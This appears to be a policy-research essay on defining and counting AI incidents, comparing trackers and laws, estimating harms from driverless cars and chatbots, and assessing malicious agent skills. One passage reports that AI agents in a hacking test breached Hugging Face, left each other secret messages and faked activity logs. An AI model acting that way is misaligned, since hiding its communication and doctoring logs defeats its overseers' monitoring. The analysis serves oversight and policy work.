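| OECD | Incident | Probably an incident | Hazard |
| CSET | AI harm | Probably AI harm | Possibly, as imminent harm |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Unclear | No |
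| SB 53 | No | No, according to the state | No |

No event has the same answer in every row. Even the fatal crash falls outside California's definition, because the car's driving software is unlikely to be a frontier model. California learns about crashes during testing through its separate rule on driverless-car collisions.

These disagreements could produce very different totals even when the safety of AI is the same. Suppose a country has ten fatal crashes, one breach like the one at Hugging Face and 500 intercepted doses in one year, and all of them become public. The AI Incident Database's definition would give 511 incidents. The OECD's would probably give 11 incidents and 500 hazards. The EU's would give 10 or 11 serious incidents, and California's would give no critical safety incidents. In practice, differences in coverage can easily affect totals more than differences in definition,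 as the database's much smaller real total shows.

The intercepted dose is the hardest to classify, even for editors who share a definition. Atherton and McGregor count a near harm only when something independent of the AI system prevented the outcome, such as a bank employee who stops a customer from sending money to a fraudster with a cloned voice. The dose qualifies because the nurse stopped it. If the chatbot's own dose checker had blocked the order, the event would usually not count, because the safeguard was part of the system. It would probably not count either if the doctor had noticed the mistake before ordering the drug, since the guide usually classifies a wrong answer that nobody relies on as an issue or a product error. The distinction makes sense for recording how close a patient came to harm, but the chatbot gave the same dangerous answer in all three cases, so the count is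 a poor measure of how often chatbots get doses wrong.

### Why California did not require a report of the breach

Three of the four categories in California's definition require actual harm, such as injury, death or catastrophic damage. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

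In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the breach might meet some of these conditions but probably not all. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks, so the exception for evaluations arguably did not apply. Public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, so it was unclear whether they had deceived anyone. The condition on catastrophic risk looked hardest to meet, since nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited.

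On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Later that month, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation with the research group Redwood Research. According to Mission Local, the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This greatly strengthens the evidence of deception but adds much less evidence of a higher catastrophic risk, so the state may still be right under the current wording.

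The order of events also supports Arnold and Llerena's objection to the law's design. A developer must establish whether its model was deceptive, and what that implies about catastrophic risk, before it knows whether it has to file a report. But the purpose of requiring reports is to find out such things. In this case, the evidence of faked logs became public because OpenAI chose to let investigators in, and only after a state official had said that no report was due.

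OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The notification doesn't establish that the breach was a "serious incident" under the AI Act, because a company may report an event as a precaution. Still, the EU was notified of an event that California did not require OpenAI to report. A researcher comparing official records from the two jurisdictions could mistake that difference in law for a difference in what happened.

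Few people involved have defended the current threshold. OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the breach, alleging that the company had made AI agents without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to Bonk (2026) in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. A spokesperson for the emergency services office explained its narrower approach, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable.

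The breach gives limited support to the argument for a shared definition, because such a definition is useful only if it includes the events its users want to know about. California, New York and Illinois already use the same definition of a critical safety incident, as supporters of standardisation want. Their counts should be comparable, but the same kinds of event will be missing from all of them. New York's earlier text tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The state replaced that text with California's wording, which made the law more uniform but still doesn't cover a breach like this one.

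### One incident or many

Two trackers that use the same definition of an incident can still report different counts. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the example of facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. The AI Incident Database had received at least nine reports about these systems, but its editors had not admitted any as an incident because they were waiting for a known case of misidentification. If someone then reported every misidentification, there would be far too many for the editors to process one by one.

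McGregor and colleagues proposed two new categories. An "issue" is a harm that has not yet happened or that nobody has detected. Their example is research showing that slight changes to a street sign can fool machine-learning software, a vulnerability that nobody had yet exploited on the road. A "variant" is a new event that involves the same system and causes as a known incident and does similar harm. Editors attach the variant to the existing record instead of opening a new one, and give it its own number, such as AIID:12.3 for a variant of incident 12.

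The rule keeps the workload manageable, but it makes the total closer to a count of distinct failures than a count of harms. If a checkpoint system misidentifies 200 people, editors could record one incident and 199 variants. If it misidentifies 2,000 people the next year, the number of incidents need not change. A developer who wants to avoid known failures needs this kind of total, but a government that wants to know how many people are affected needs a count of harms.

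The current rules allow exceptions. Editors may open a new incident for a repeat event if merging it would obscure a distinct place, victim or institutional response. They may also record a whole campaign, such as a series of deepfakes by one group, and separately record an episode within it that has its own victim and consequences. Both records are useful to someone searching the database, but a simple total counts that episode twice. Atherton and McGregor warn editors against creating separate records just to cover every post or target, and tell researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

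The OECD's definition allows a "series of events" to be one incident, but its monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. News of the Hugging Face breach came out over several months, with the company's disclosure on 16 July, OpenAI's admission on 21 July, the hearing in August, METR's investigation later that month and the lawsuit in November. The AI Incident Database's rules treat a lawsuit or an investigation as a further report on the same incident. In the OECD's monitor, the breach could become several incidents unless the software that groups similar summaries combines them.

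Sidhu and colleagues list how to count incidents as an open problem. They ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model does to many people or across many deployments. If a shared definition doesn't specify what counts as one incident, two trackers could still report 1 and 200 incidents for the same events.

### Whether several classifications should coexist

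The AI Incident Database has always been run on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. It hosts several taxonomies, or systems for sorting incidents into categories, and designates none as official. Some sort incidents by cause, such as biased data, and others by harm, such as physical injury or financial loss. The fatal crash could correctly be classified as a failure of perception in one taxonomy and a physical harm in another. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to classify the database's records under several taxonomies.

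Standardising the definition of an AI incident too early could fix a boundary in place before anyone knows which events matter. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* contrasts AI with aviation, where an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life and an incident is an event that substantially raises the risk of one. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns them. Experts still disagree about what AI is, so the database's founders chose criteria that editors could adapt as new cases came in. Definitions may also need to differ because they serve different purposes. For example, a law that requires companies to act within days needs a higher threshold than an archive for researchers.

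Sidhu and colleagues reply that a tracker can use several taxonomies at once because they help answer different questions about incidents already in the records. A definition, however, sets legal obligations and determines which events enter the records at all. If two research groups sort the same 100 incidents into different categories, either can sort them again using the other's system. But if one group left out near misses when it collected the data, it can't recover them later by changing the categories.

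This reply is convincing about what trackers should collect, but it is a weaker argument for giving every law the same threshold, because a narrow count can be taken from broad records if they contain the facts the threshold depends on. US aviation already works roughly this way. McGregor and colleagues explain that operators must always report accidents but can choose whether to report incidents, unless an authority requires it. They expected AI regulators to adopt a similar division and to differ on where to draw the line between incidents and issues. Arnold and Llerena likewise suggest broad categories for short, simple reports and narrow ones for more demanding disclosures.

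Trackers and regulators could therefore share a broad definition and record the same facts about each event, such as whether harm occurred, how severe it was or what prevented it, and what kind of model was involved. Each could then apply its own threshold and publish the result beside the shared count. Under California's threshold, the invented country could still have no critical safety incidents, but readers would also see the 511 events to which the threshold was applied.

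Even then, many events would be hard to classify. In an early classification of 100 incidents using CSET's system, the AI Incident Database lists 41 in which harm occurred, 15 near misses and 44 that were unclear between the two. A tracker that required actual harm could count anywhere from 41 to 85 of these incidents, depending on how it treated the unclear ones. Better wording might settle some of those, but someone would have to investigate the rest.

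## The case for measuring exposure and reporting before comparing counts

Even if investigators classified every unclear event correctly, the total would not show whether AI systems were becoming more dangerous. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that AI's potential to cause harm had become clearer, and that reports of AI-related incidents had risen 50% in a year. But the rise alone doesn't show whether exposure, harm per use or the share of harms recorded had changed.

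Abraham and colleagues give an example of how quickly a tracker's output can be reported as a research finding. The AI Incident Database published a blog post describing deepfake-enabled fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline credited a "study" with finding such fraud on an industrial scale.

Abraham et al. and Mengesha et al. would therefore measure exposure and reporting before comparing counts. On this view, researchers need a precise definition of the kind of harm they are counting, but not a single definition that covers every AI incident. Driverless cars in California are a good test of this view because companies there must report both collisions and mileage.

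### Six phases

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, case counts were too unreliable to show the true infection rate, so health agencies classified outbreaks into broad phases and matched their response to the phase. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for types of AI incident.

| Phase | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, perhaps only because nobody detected one |
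| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic and few for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents are growing faster than use, and no effective controls exist yet |
| Endemic, unmitigated | Incidents have settled at a high rate |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe |
| Rare, mitigated | Controls keep incidents few and mild for the amount of use |

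A regulator might only monitor an incident type during the first two phases, but send investigators during rapid expansion or an unmitigated endemic phase. An incident type can also return to an earlier phase, for example when a control stops working.

Every phase after the first depends on how much people use the system. For most of the driverless-car series, Abraham and colleagues had no mileage data, so their software classified each month by how far its incident count was from the average and whether counts were rising. The AI Incident Database has no driverless-car incidents in 57% of months, so a single incident put a month above average, and the software never classified a month as "rare". A small change to one threshold also moved 26 of the 128 months between "endemic, mitigated" and "endemic, unmitigated".

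### The test against California's collision reports

Abraham and colleagues treated the state's collision reports as the best available approximation of the truth. The monthly counts in the two series were only weakly correlated (0.123), and allowing for late reports barely raised the correlation.

They then assigned a phase to every month in each series. The phases matched in 15.3% of 85 months, compared with the 9.7% they expected by chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

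**kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062**

The paper dates the comparison from January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, but the percentages fit 85 months, so either the dates or the number of months must be wrong.

Some of the disagreement was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. According to the paper, California had at least one collision every month, so its series was never in that phase. All 13 matches therefore came from the other 39 months, where chance would have produced about eight. The database did slightly better in those months than the kappa suggests, but it still gave the wrong phase in two-thirds of them.

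The database also missed turning points. An algorithm for detecting lasting shifts found five in the state's series and three in the database's, and only two coincided. For example, Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. State reports of Cruise collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The database's count of driverless-car incidents rose slightly over the following six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a spike in media coverage. The rise wasn't statistically significant, but the count gave no sign that one of the state's two largest sources of collisions had almost disappeared.

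### Whether the two series cover the same cars

The two series don't cover the same cars in the same places, so their low correlation isn't strong evidence of poor reporting. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the database's incidents come from several jurisdictions. One of the 75 incidents is a set of allegations from 2021 that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance features, which is neither a collision nor about a driverless car. The team excluded Tesla and concentrated on California when they later read the incident reports, but the statistical comparison appears to use the full series.

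The state's series also has gaps. *Reporting Collisions*, in the California Code of Regulations, covers cars operating under a testing permit. The California Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for testing with a safety driver, driverless testing, and deployment. A bill in the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session would have required collision reports in both the testing and deployment phases, which suggests that the existing rule did not. A company could therefore move its cars to a deployment permit and stop appearing in the state's counts while journalists continued to report its crashes.

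A fairer test would keep only the database incidents that involved cars with testing permits in California. It would probably give a higher correlation, but an imprecise one, because the database has at most four incidents in any month even before this filtering.

The sampling frame can't explain everything, though. Cruise's collisions disappeared from the state's reports because its cars had stopped driving, not because they had moved to a different permit. The database also misses most collisions. Abraham and colleagues analysed 793 state collision reports, so the database's 75 incidents would be less than a tenth of that number even if all of them were collisions in California. Many of the missing collisions were probably too minor to make the news.

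A rate per mile can also be distorted when the incidents and the miles don't cover the same driving. Abraham and colleagues divided 39 database incidents by 23.4 million miles to get 1.67 incidents per million miles between December 2020 and November 2024. But some of the incidents happened outside California, while the miles come from California's mileage reports. According to the trade publication CollisionWeek, those reports exclude testing in other states and testing of cars below automation Level 3, which need constant human supervision. The rate fell over the period, but the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.274). The paper plausibly suggests that more driving, rather than more dangerous driving, explains the incidents, but these data don't establish it.

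Mengesha and colleagues have better evidence because they used federal crash reports and national mileage. Crashes involving automated driving systems rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while miles driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million. The rate therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 crashes per million miles.

The weakest step in this calculation is the mileage for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues extrapolated it from Waymo's published milestones by assuming that Waymo drives about 58% of all driverless miles, the average of 49% and 68%, but the 68% is Waymo's share of crash reports, not miles. Even if Waymo drove 68% of the miles, the total for 2025 would be about 137 million and the rate about 7.5, which is still a clear fall.

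### What expert readers can add

Abraham and colleagues conclude that software can't determine a phase from news-based counts alone, and that expert panels should make that judgment with the software's help. To show how, they read the database's reports on driverless cars and identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion in California in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023. The two Cruise dates fall within six months of shifts in California's data.

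This is weak evidence for expert panels, because the researchers did the reading themselves, in a paper that also analyses the state's data. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, and that incidents therefore mostly follow mileage. That is reasonable for driverless cars, but it rules out the kind of change a regulator would most want to detect. A stronger test would have outside experts date the shifts from news reports before seeing the state's figures.

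Experts have even less evidence when nobody measures exposure. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used GitHub stars, which programmers give to projects as a kind of bookmark, as a proxy for exposure to eight deepfake tools. Stars reflect interest in a tool, but they don't measure how many fakes people made with it. After adjusting for stars and media attention, the team found a lasting rise in deepfake incidents from March 2022. Their six-phase rules classified the period after that as "endemic, mitigated", while a simplified version classified it as "endemic, unmitigated". They chose "unmitigated" because they knew of no outside intervention that had structurally lowered the risk. That choice may well be right, but it was based on a judgment about policy rather than on the data.

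### Asking a narrower question

Mengesha and colleagues avoid much of the argument over definitions by starting with a "monitoring question", which has four parts. The subject is who or what is at risk, the opportunity is what exposes them to harm, the risk event is the harm to count, and the timeframe is the period covered. For self-harm, they considered conversations in which US users seek support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked how many each year include a response that encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. The question specifies both the cases and the denominator, so nobody has to decide whether each conversation is an "AI incident".

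The analyst estimates harm and exposure separately and grades the evidence for each. Tier 1 is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as official crash reports. In Tier 2 the analyst combines partial sources, and in Tier 3 experts suggest a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst moves to Tier 4 and gives no estimate. The weaker of the harm and exposure grades determines confidence in the result.

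Finally, the analyst compares two periods and places the harm on a grid.

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating: monitor closely | Escalating: urgent attention |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding: continue the current strategy | Concentrating: targeted protection |

If either trend is flat or too uncertain, the harm is labeled "unclassifiable". The labels describe direction, not scale. Driverless cars are labeled "mitigating" although their crashes nearly doubled.

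### Chatbots and self-harm

No public source gives the number of conversations in the self-harm question, so Mengesha and colleagues built a Tier 2 estimate from figures about ChatGPT. In January 2024, ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users, about 18% of them in the US. It received about 75% of web traffic to the main chatbots. That implies about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots (140 million × 0.18 ÷ 0.75). By December 2025, the estimate was about 243 million.

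OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applied to 34 million people, that is about 51,000 people a week. Adding up the weekly figures gives about 4 million for 2024 and 12 million for 2025. These totals count a user once for each week with at least one such conversation, so someone who has one every week for a month counts about four times, and someone who has three in one week counts once.

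To estimate harm, the researchers assumed that chatbots responded badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. These rates gave them 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so their estimated harm per conversation fell from 0.60 to 0.33.

The incident trackers give very different impressions of the same two years.

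| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Harms estimated from those entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | At least 5,000 times |
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | 10 times |
| Individual cases left after removing the OECD's duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
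| Estimated harm per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.55 times |

The database's 12 entries for 2025 were six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three general reports. A language model estimated how many harms each entry described, and the researchers' software added up the estimates. Two of the general reports make up most of the total, and one of them covered an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Those users were exposed to possible harm, but the statement doesn't show that a chatbot responded badly to each of them, so the "harm" count probably includes a good deal of exposure.

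Mengesha and colleagues use tracker counts only as a lower limit on harm, and note that these counts at least point in the same direction as their main estimate. Even that reads too much into the counts, because under their published procedure analysts should abstain when either period has fewer than three matching entries, and the database had only two for 2024.

### How far OpenAI's figures can stretch

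The fall from 0.60 to 0.33 is mostly an assumption rather than a finding. The harm estimate is exposure multiplied by the share of bad responses, so dividing it by exposure gives that share back, averaged over the year. Overestimating the number of conversations tenfold in both years would have produced exactly the same fall.

The result depends on the shares of 60%, 20% and 8%, which come from OpenAI's tests. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic", so the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million could easily be far too high. If chatbots fail a tenth as often in ordinary conversations as in these tests, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000.

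The direction of the trend has better support. OpenAI separately estimated that its October 2025 update reduced bad responses about self-harm in real use by 65%. Clinicians who compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers, a smaller improvement than Mengesha and colleagues assumed. Applying the 52% reduction to their starting figure of 60% would give a failure rate of about 29% rather than 8% for the last three months of 2025, and about 41% rather than 33% for the whole year. Harm per conversation would still have fallen. But all of this evidence comes from OpenAI, whose product is being evaluated, and its clinicians agreed with each other on only 71–77% of ratings.

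Extending these figures to every chatbot distorts the overall trend less than it might seem. If ChatGPT handled two-thirds of conversations in 2025, the overall failure rate would have fallen to about 42% even if every other chatbot continued to fail 60% of the time. However, things could have become worse for some groups while the average improved. Most of the widely reported suicides involved teenagers, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that companion chatbots such as Character.AI are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users. OpenAI's figures don't show whether those products became safer.

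The estimated growth in exposure is also uncertain. OpenAI published its 0.15% figure in October 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues applied it to every month from January 2024. But in a survey they cite, the share of US adults using chatbots for health information doubled between 2024 and 2025. If the share discussing suicide rose too, exposure more than tripled.

Mengesha and colleagues assign a probability of 58.6% to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating". These figures assume that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They also include a deliberate penalty for doubt about the direction of the trends. Without that penalty, the same inputs give "mitigating" about 82%. Neither the 58.6% nor the 82% is very meaningful, because the model treats errors in harm and exposure as independent even though the researchers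 calculated one from the other.

### Whether stable biases cancel out

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a stable bias affects both periods equally. The arithmetic is sound, and the CDC uses the same reasoning to track trends in diseases with many unrecorded cases.

But the self-harm estimates suggest that coverage was not stable. The AI Incident Database had 2 entries for an estimated 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024, or 0.8 per million, and 12 for an estimated 4 million in 2025, or 3 per million. If the estimates are right, coverage rose 3.6-fold in one year, or 1.8-fold counting only the individual cases. Neither figure is precise with so few entries, but an analyst who assumed stable coverage would have concluded that harm had grown three- to sixfold, rather than 1.7-fold.

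Coverage can change this quickly because a harm has to pass several filters before a tracker records it. Mengesha and colleagues list six. If each filter passes half of the cases that reach it, the tracker records 1.6% of all cases. If families and journalists then learn to ask whether a chatbot was involved, so that somebody connects every recognised harm to AI, the count doubles even though the amount of harm hasn't changed.

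Trackers also revise their past counts. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database continually updates its figures, including those for earlier years. An analyst who compares last year's published total with this year's may therefore be comparing totals from different stages of data collection. Counts from official crash reports are likely to be more stable, because companies have to file them whether or not journalists cover the crash.

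### Harms that attackers hide

Mengesha and colleagues examined five monitoring questions and could classify only two, those on driverless cars and self-harm. They found too little data on wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors, AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, and investment scams that use deepfakes.

For these scams, we have only a rough reporting rate and no measure of exposure. Complaints to the FBI about online investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but there is no earlier figure to compare because the FBI's report for that year was the first to include a section on AI. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only 4.8% of fraud victims complain to a government body or consumer organisation, which would make the real number of victims about twenty times the number of complaints. That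 rate is old and doesn't specifically cover deepfakes. Nobody knows how many people the scammers tried to deceive, which is the exposure figure we would need.

Abstaining is the right response to such data, but it limits what this approach can do. The approach works best where a company or regulator already keeps counts, so it is less useful for scams, because the people who run them have strong reasons not to keep any.

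### What companies tell investors

US-listed companies face legal liability for misleading investors, so their filings are a possible alternative to news reports as a source on incidents. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) tested how many known incidents appear in these filings. It matched 307 incidents in the AI Incident Database to 21 US-listed companies and searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after each incident.

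Company filings specifically identified only four incidents (1.3%). For another three, the company reported a related legal consequence, such as a lawsuit, bringing the total to seven (2.3%). In 278 cases the company discussed the same kind of technology or harm only in general terms, and in 22 the researchers found nothing related. Missed disclosures probably don't explain the low count, because the researchers read all the relevant filings for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents in full and found none.

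The 1.3% reporting rate covers only incidents that a news-based tracker had already recorded. Chincholikar and Chawla started from that tracker's database, so their method could not find failures that a company disclosed but journalists ignored, or that nobody outside the company knew about. Dividing the four disclosures by 1.3% therefore gives the same 307 incidents, not an estimate of all AI incidents at these companies.

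The low rate is also compatible with companies obeying the law, which requires them to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. Four very large companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft) account for 238 of the 307 incidents, and an event can be disastrous for one person without visibly affecting Alphabet's accounts. The incidents that companies did disclose tended to involve large sums or formal legal action, including costs of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at General Motors for Cruise.

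*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rate using three trackers and a wider set of companies. The companies themselves had reported 33 of 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. The two studies share many of the same incidents and filings, so their findings are only partly independent. Both also exclude private companies such as OpenAI, which, according to *Whose Risks Count?*, is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

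General warnings about AI are far more common, and they have increased for reasons that may have little to do with harm. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a rise in the share of S&P 500 companies that name AI as a material risk, from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. In their own data, the share of incidents for which the company disclosed the relevant type of risk neither before nor after the event fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies began to disclose many types of AI risk at around the same time, after the release of ChatGPT. Filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Comparing the two kinds of harm using these warnings would mostly measure which kind worries investors.

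## The case for validating detection tools: the example of agent skills

For most AI harms, nobody outside the companies knows the exposure. For agent skills, researchers can measure it by downloading and counting every skill in a marketplace. Yet published figures for the share of skills that are malicious or flawed range from 0.16% to 46.8%. This spread is the best argument for validating detection tools first.

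A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an AI agent how to do a task such as summarising a spreadsheet. Anthropic introduced skills in its coding agent, Claude Code, in October 2025, and agents from OpenAI and Google now accept the same format. Skills run with the user's permissions, so a malicious one can steal passwords or files. Anyone can publish one, and marketplaces have far too many to check by hand. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that listings on ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw, nearly doubled from 33,399 in March 2026 to 65,175 in June.

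About a dozen research groups studied overlapping collections of skills within a year, so we can hold some parts of the rate fixed and see how the others vary.

### What the published rates count

In March 2026, Holzbauer and colleagues compared the scan results that three marketplaces publish for their own skills. Other researchers ran their own scans. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues used a scanner from their employer, the security company Snyk (*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, 2026). Liu, Wang and colleagues built a tool that combines fixed rules with language models (*Agent Skills in the Wild*, 2026), and Ling, Zhong and Huang assessed one large marketplace (*Agent Skills*, 2026). Liu, Chen and colleagues counted only skills that they had run and confirmed as malicious (*Do Not Mention This to the User*, 2026).

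| Source | Share | What counts | Detector | Skills and date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ClawHub | 46.8% | Flagged as suspicious or malicious | VirusTotal and a language-model scanner | Its own, March 2026 |
| Skills.sh | 23.0% | Flagged | Several outside companies' scanners | Its own, March 2026 |
| SkillsDirectory | 6.0% | Flagged | More than 50 fixed rules | Its own, March 2026 |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 13.4% | At least one critical issue | Language-model judges and fixed rules | 3,984, mainly ClawHub, February 2026 |
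| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 36.82% | Any issue | The same | The same |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 26.1% | At least one vulnerability, broadly defined | Fixed rules, then language models | 31,132 from two marketplaces, December 2025 |
| Ling and colleagues | 9% | Critical flaw | The researchers' own assessment | 40,285 from Skills.sh, published February 2026 |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 0.16% | Confirmed malicious behaviour | Fixed rules and a language model, test runs, then two reviewers | 98,380 from two marketplaces, January 2026 |

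Several of these figures include skills that are clearly not malicious. Snyk's list of issues includes direct access to money, which any banking skill needs. The Snyk report also describes its 36.82% both as the share of skills with an issue at any severity level and as the share with an issue at a level other than critical. On the second reading, the share with any issue could be as high as 50.2%.

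The effect of the definition is clearest in the two papers led by Yi Liu, which share four authors and draw on the same two marketplaces a month apart. The December study counted malicious code, careless code and patterns that could cause harm, because its detector could not reliably distinguish them. In January, the researchers found 4,287 skills that matched suspicious patterns and ran each one in an isolated environment. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, and two reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious. The January rate is about 160 times lower than the December rate, mostly because it counts only skills confirmed as malicious. It is also a minimum, since the researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

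Reviewers can disagree even about confirmed cases. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, reviewed the 157 skills under a stricter rule about intent and accepted only 95 as malicious. They also reviewed a set of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, which *MalSkillBench* (2026) traces to a few large campaigns. After removing duplicates, they had 193 skills, of which 148 met their rule. Someone counting malicious skills on ClawHub could therefore report 703 or 148 from the same files.

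The choice of scanner also affects the measured rate. With the marketplaces' own scanners, the flagged shares of skills on ClawHub and Skills.sh differ by 24 percentage points. Holzbauer and colleagues ran Cisco's skill scanner on both marketplaces, and it flagged 16.7% of skills on ClawHub and 14.0% on Skills.sh, a gap of about 3 points. An analyser they built on OpenAI's GPT-5.3 produced a gap of about 12 points. At least half of the original gap therefore seems to come from the scanners, and the rest may reflect real differences between the skills.

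### What the 0.52% measures

Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that most flags were false alarms, because scanners usually examine a skill without the software project it belongs to. A skill that handles passwords may look suspicious on its own but make sense as part of a password manager.

To test this, they took skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own analyser had rated as high-risk, and paired each with its GitHub repository. A language model then judged 2,887 pairs from a random sample on whether the skill fitted the project and whether the project looked malicious. Only 15 pairs, or 0.52%, remained suspicious.

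The 46.8% and 0.52% figures for malicious skills have different denominators and cover different skills, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of more careful checking. The 46.8% is a share of all scanned skills on ClawHub, while the 0.52% is a share of pairs that two tools had already flagged. The sample behind the 0.52% left out ClawHub because its skills have no linked repository.

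The researchers had 8,153 doubly flagged pairs in total, and 0.52% of them is about 42, or roughly 0.02% of all 238,180 skills they collected. That share omits any malicious skills flagged by only one of the tools or by neither.

The check can also clear malicious skills. The researchers acknowledge that one inside an ordinary-looking project would probably pass. Two of them examined 18 of the flagged repositories by hand and judged them all benign, which supports their view that most flags are false. But if 15% of the flagged repositories were malicious, a random sample of 18 would still be all benign about one time in twenty. The evidence supports the conclusion that most doubly flagged skills are harmless, but it is too limited to show how many malicious skills exist.

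### Several scanners on the same skills

Running several scanners on the same skills removes differences in the sampling frame. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) ran three scanners on 67,453 skills on ClawHub at the end of May 2026. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, just over half. Of those flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by just one scanner. All three scanners flagged only 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total.

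The scanners look for different things, though. ClawHub's final automated review judged 206 skills malicious, and the table also shows how many of these each scanner had flagged.

| Scanner | What it looks for | Share of all skills flagged | Flagged among the 206 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VirusTotal | Known malware and web addresses with a bad reputation, using about 70 antivirus engines | 7.7% | 150 |
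| Static analysis | Risky patterns in text and code, such as exposed passwords | 6.6% | 26 |
| SkillSpector | Instructions that give the agent too much authority or don't disclose what the skill does | 48.7% | 14 |

A skill can be free of malware and still request far more access than it needs. If VirusTotal passed such a skill and SkillSpector flagged it, both results would be correct.

The scanners' low agreement is also partly due to differences in how many skills they flag. Static analysis flags 6.6% of skills, so all three scanners can't flag more than 6.6% in common. If they flagged skills independently, all three would flag about 0.25%, so the observed 0.69% is low but nearly three times what chance would produce. SkillSpector flags so many more skills than the others that at least 71% of flagged skills would have had a single flag even with the greatest possible overlap, which makes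 the observed 81.9% much less striking than it looks.

Koc and colleagues conclude that the disagreement does not reflect flaws in the scanners. They work for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, and the OpenClaw Foundation, which runs ClawHub, so they have an interest in that conclusion. They also stress that SkillSpector's warnings are advisory and not accusations. But Yang and colleagues found that the tool recommends against installing 45.8% of ClawHub's skills, and many users will reasonably take such a recommendation as a verdict on the skill.

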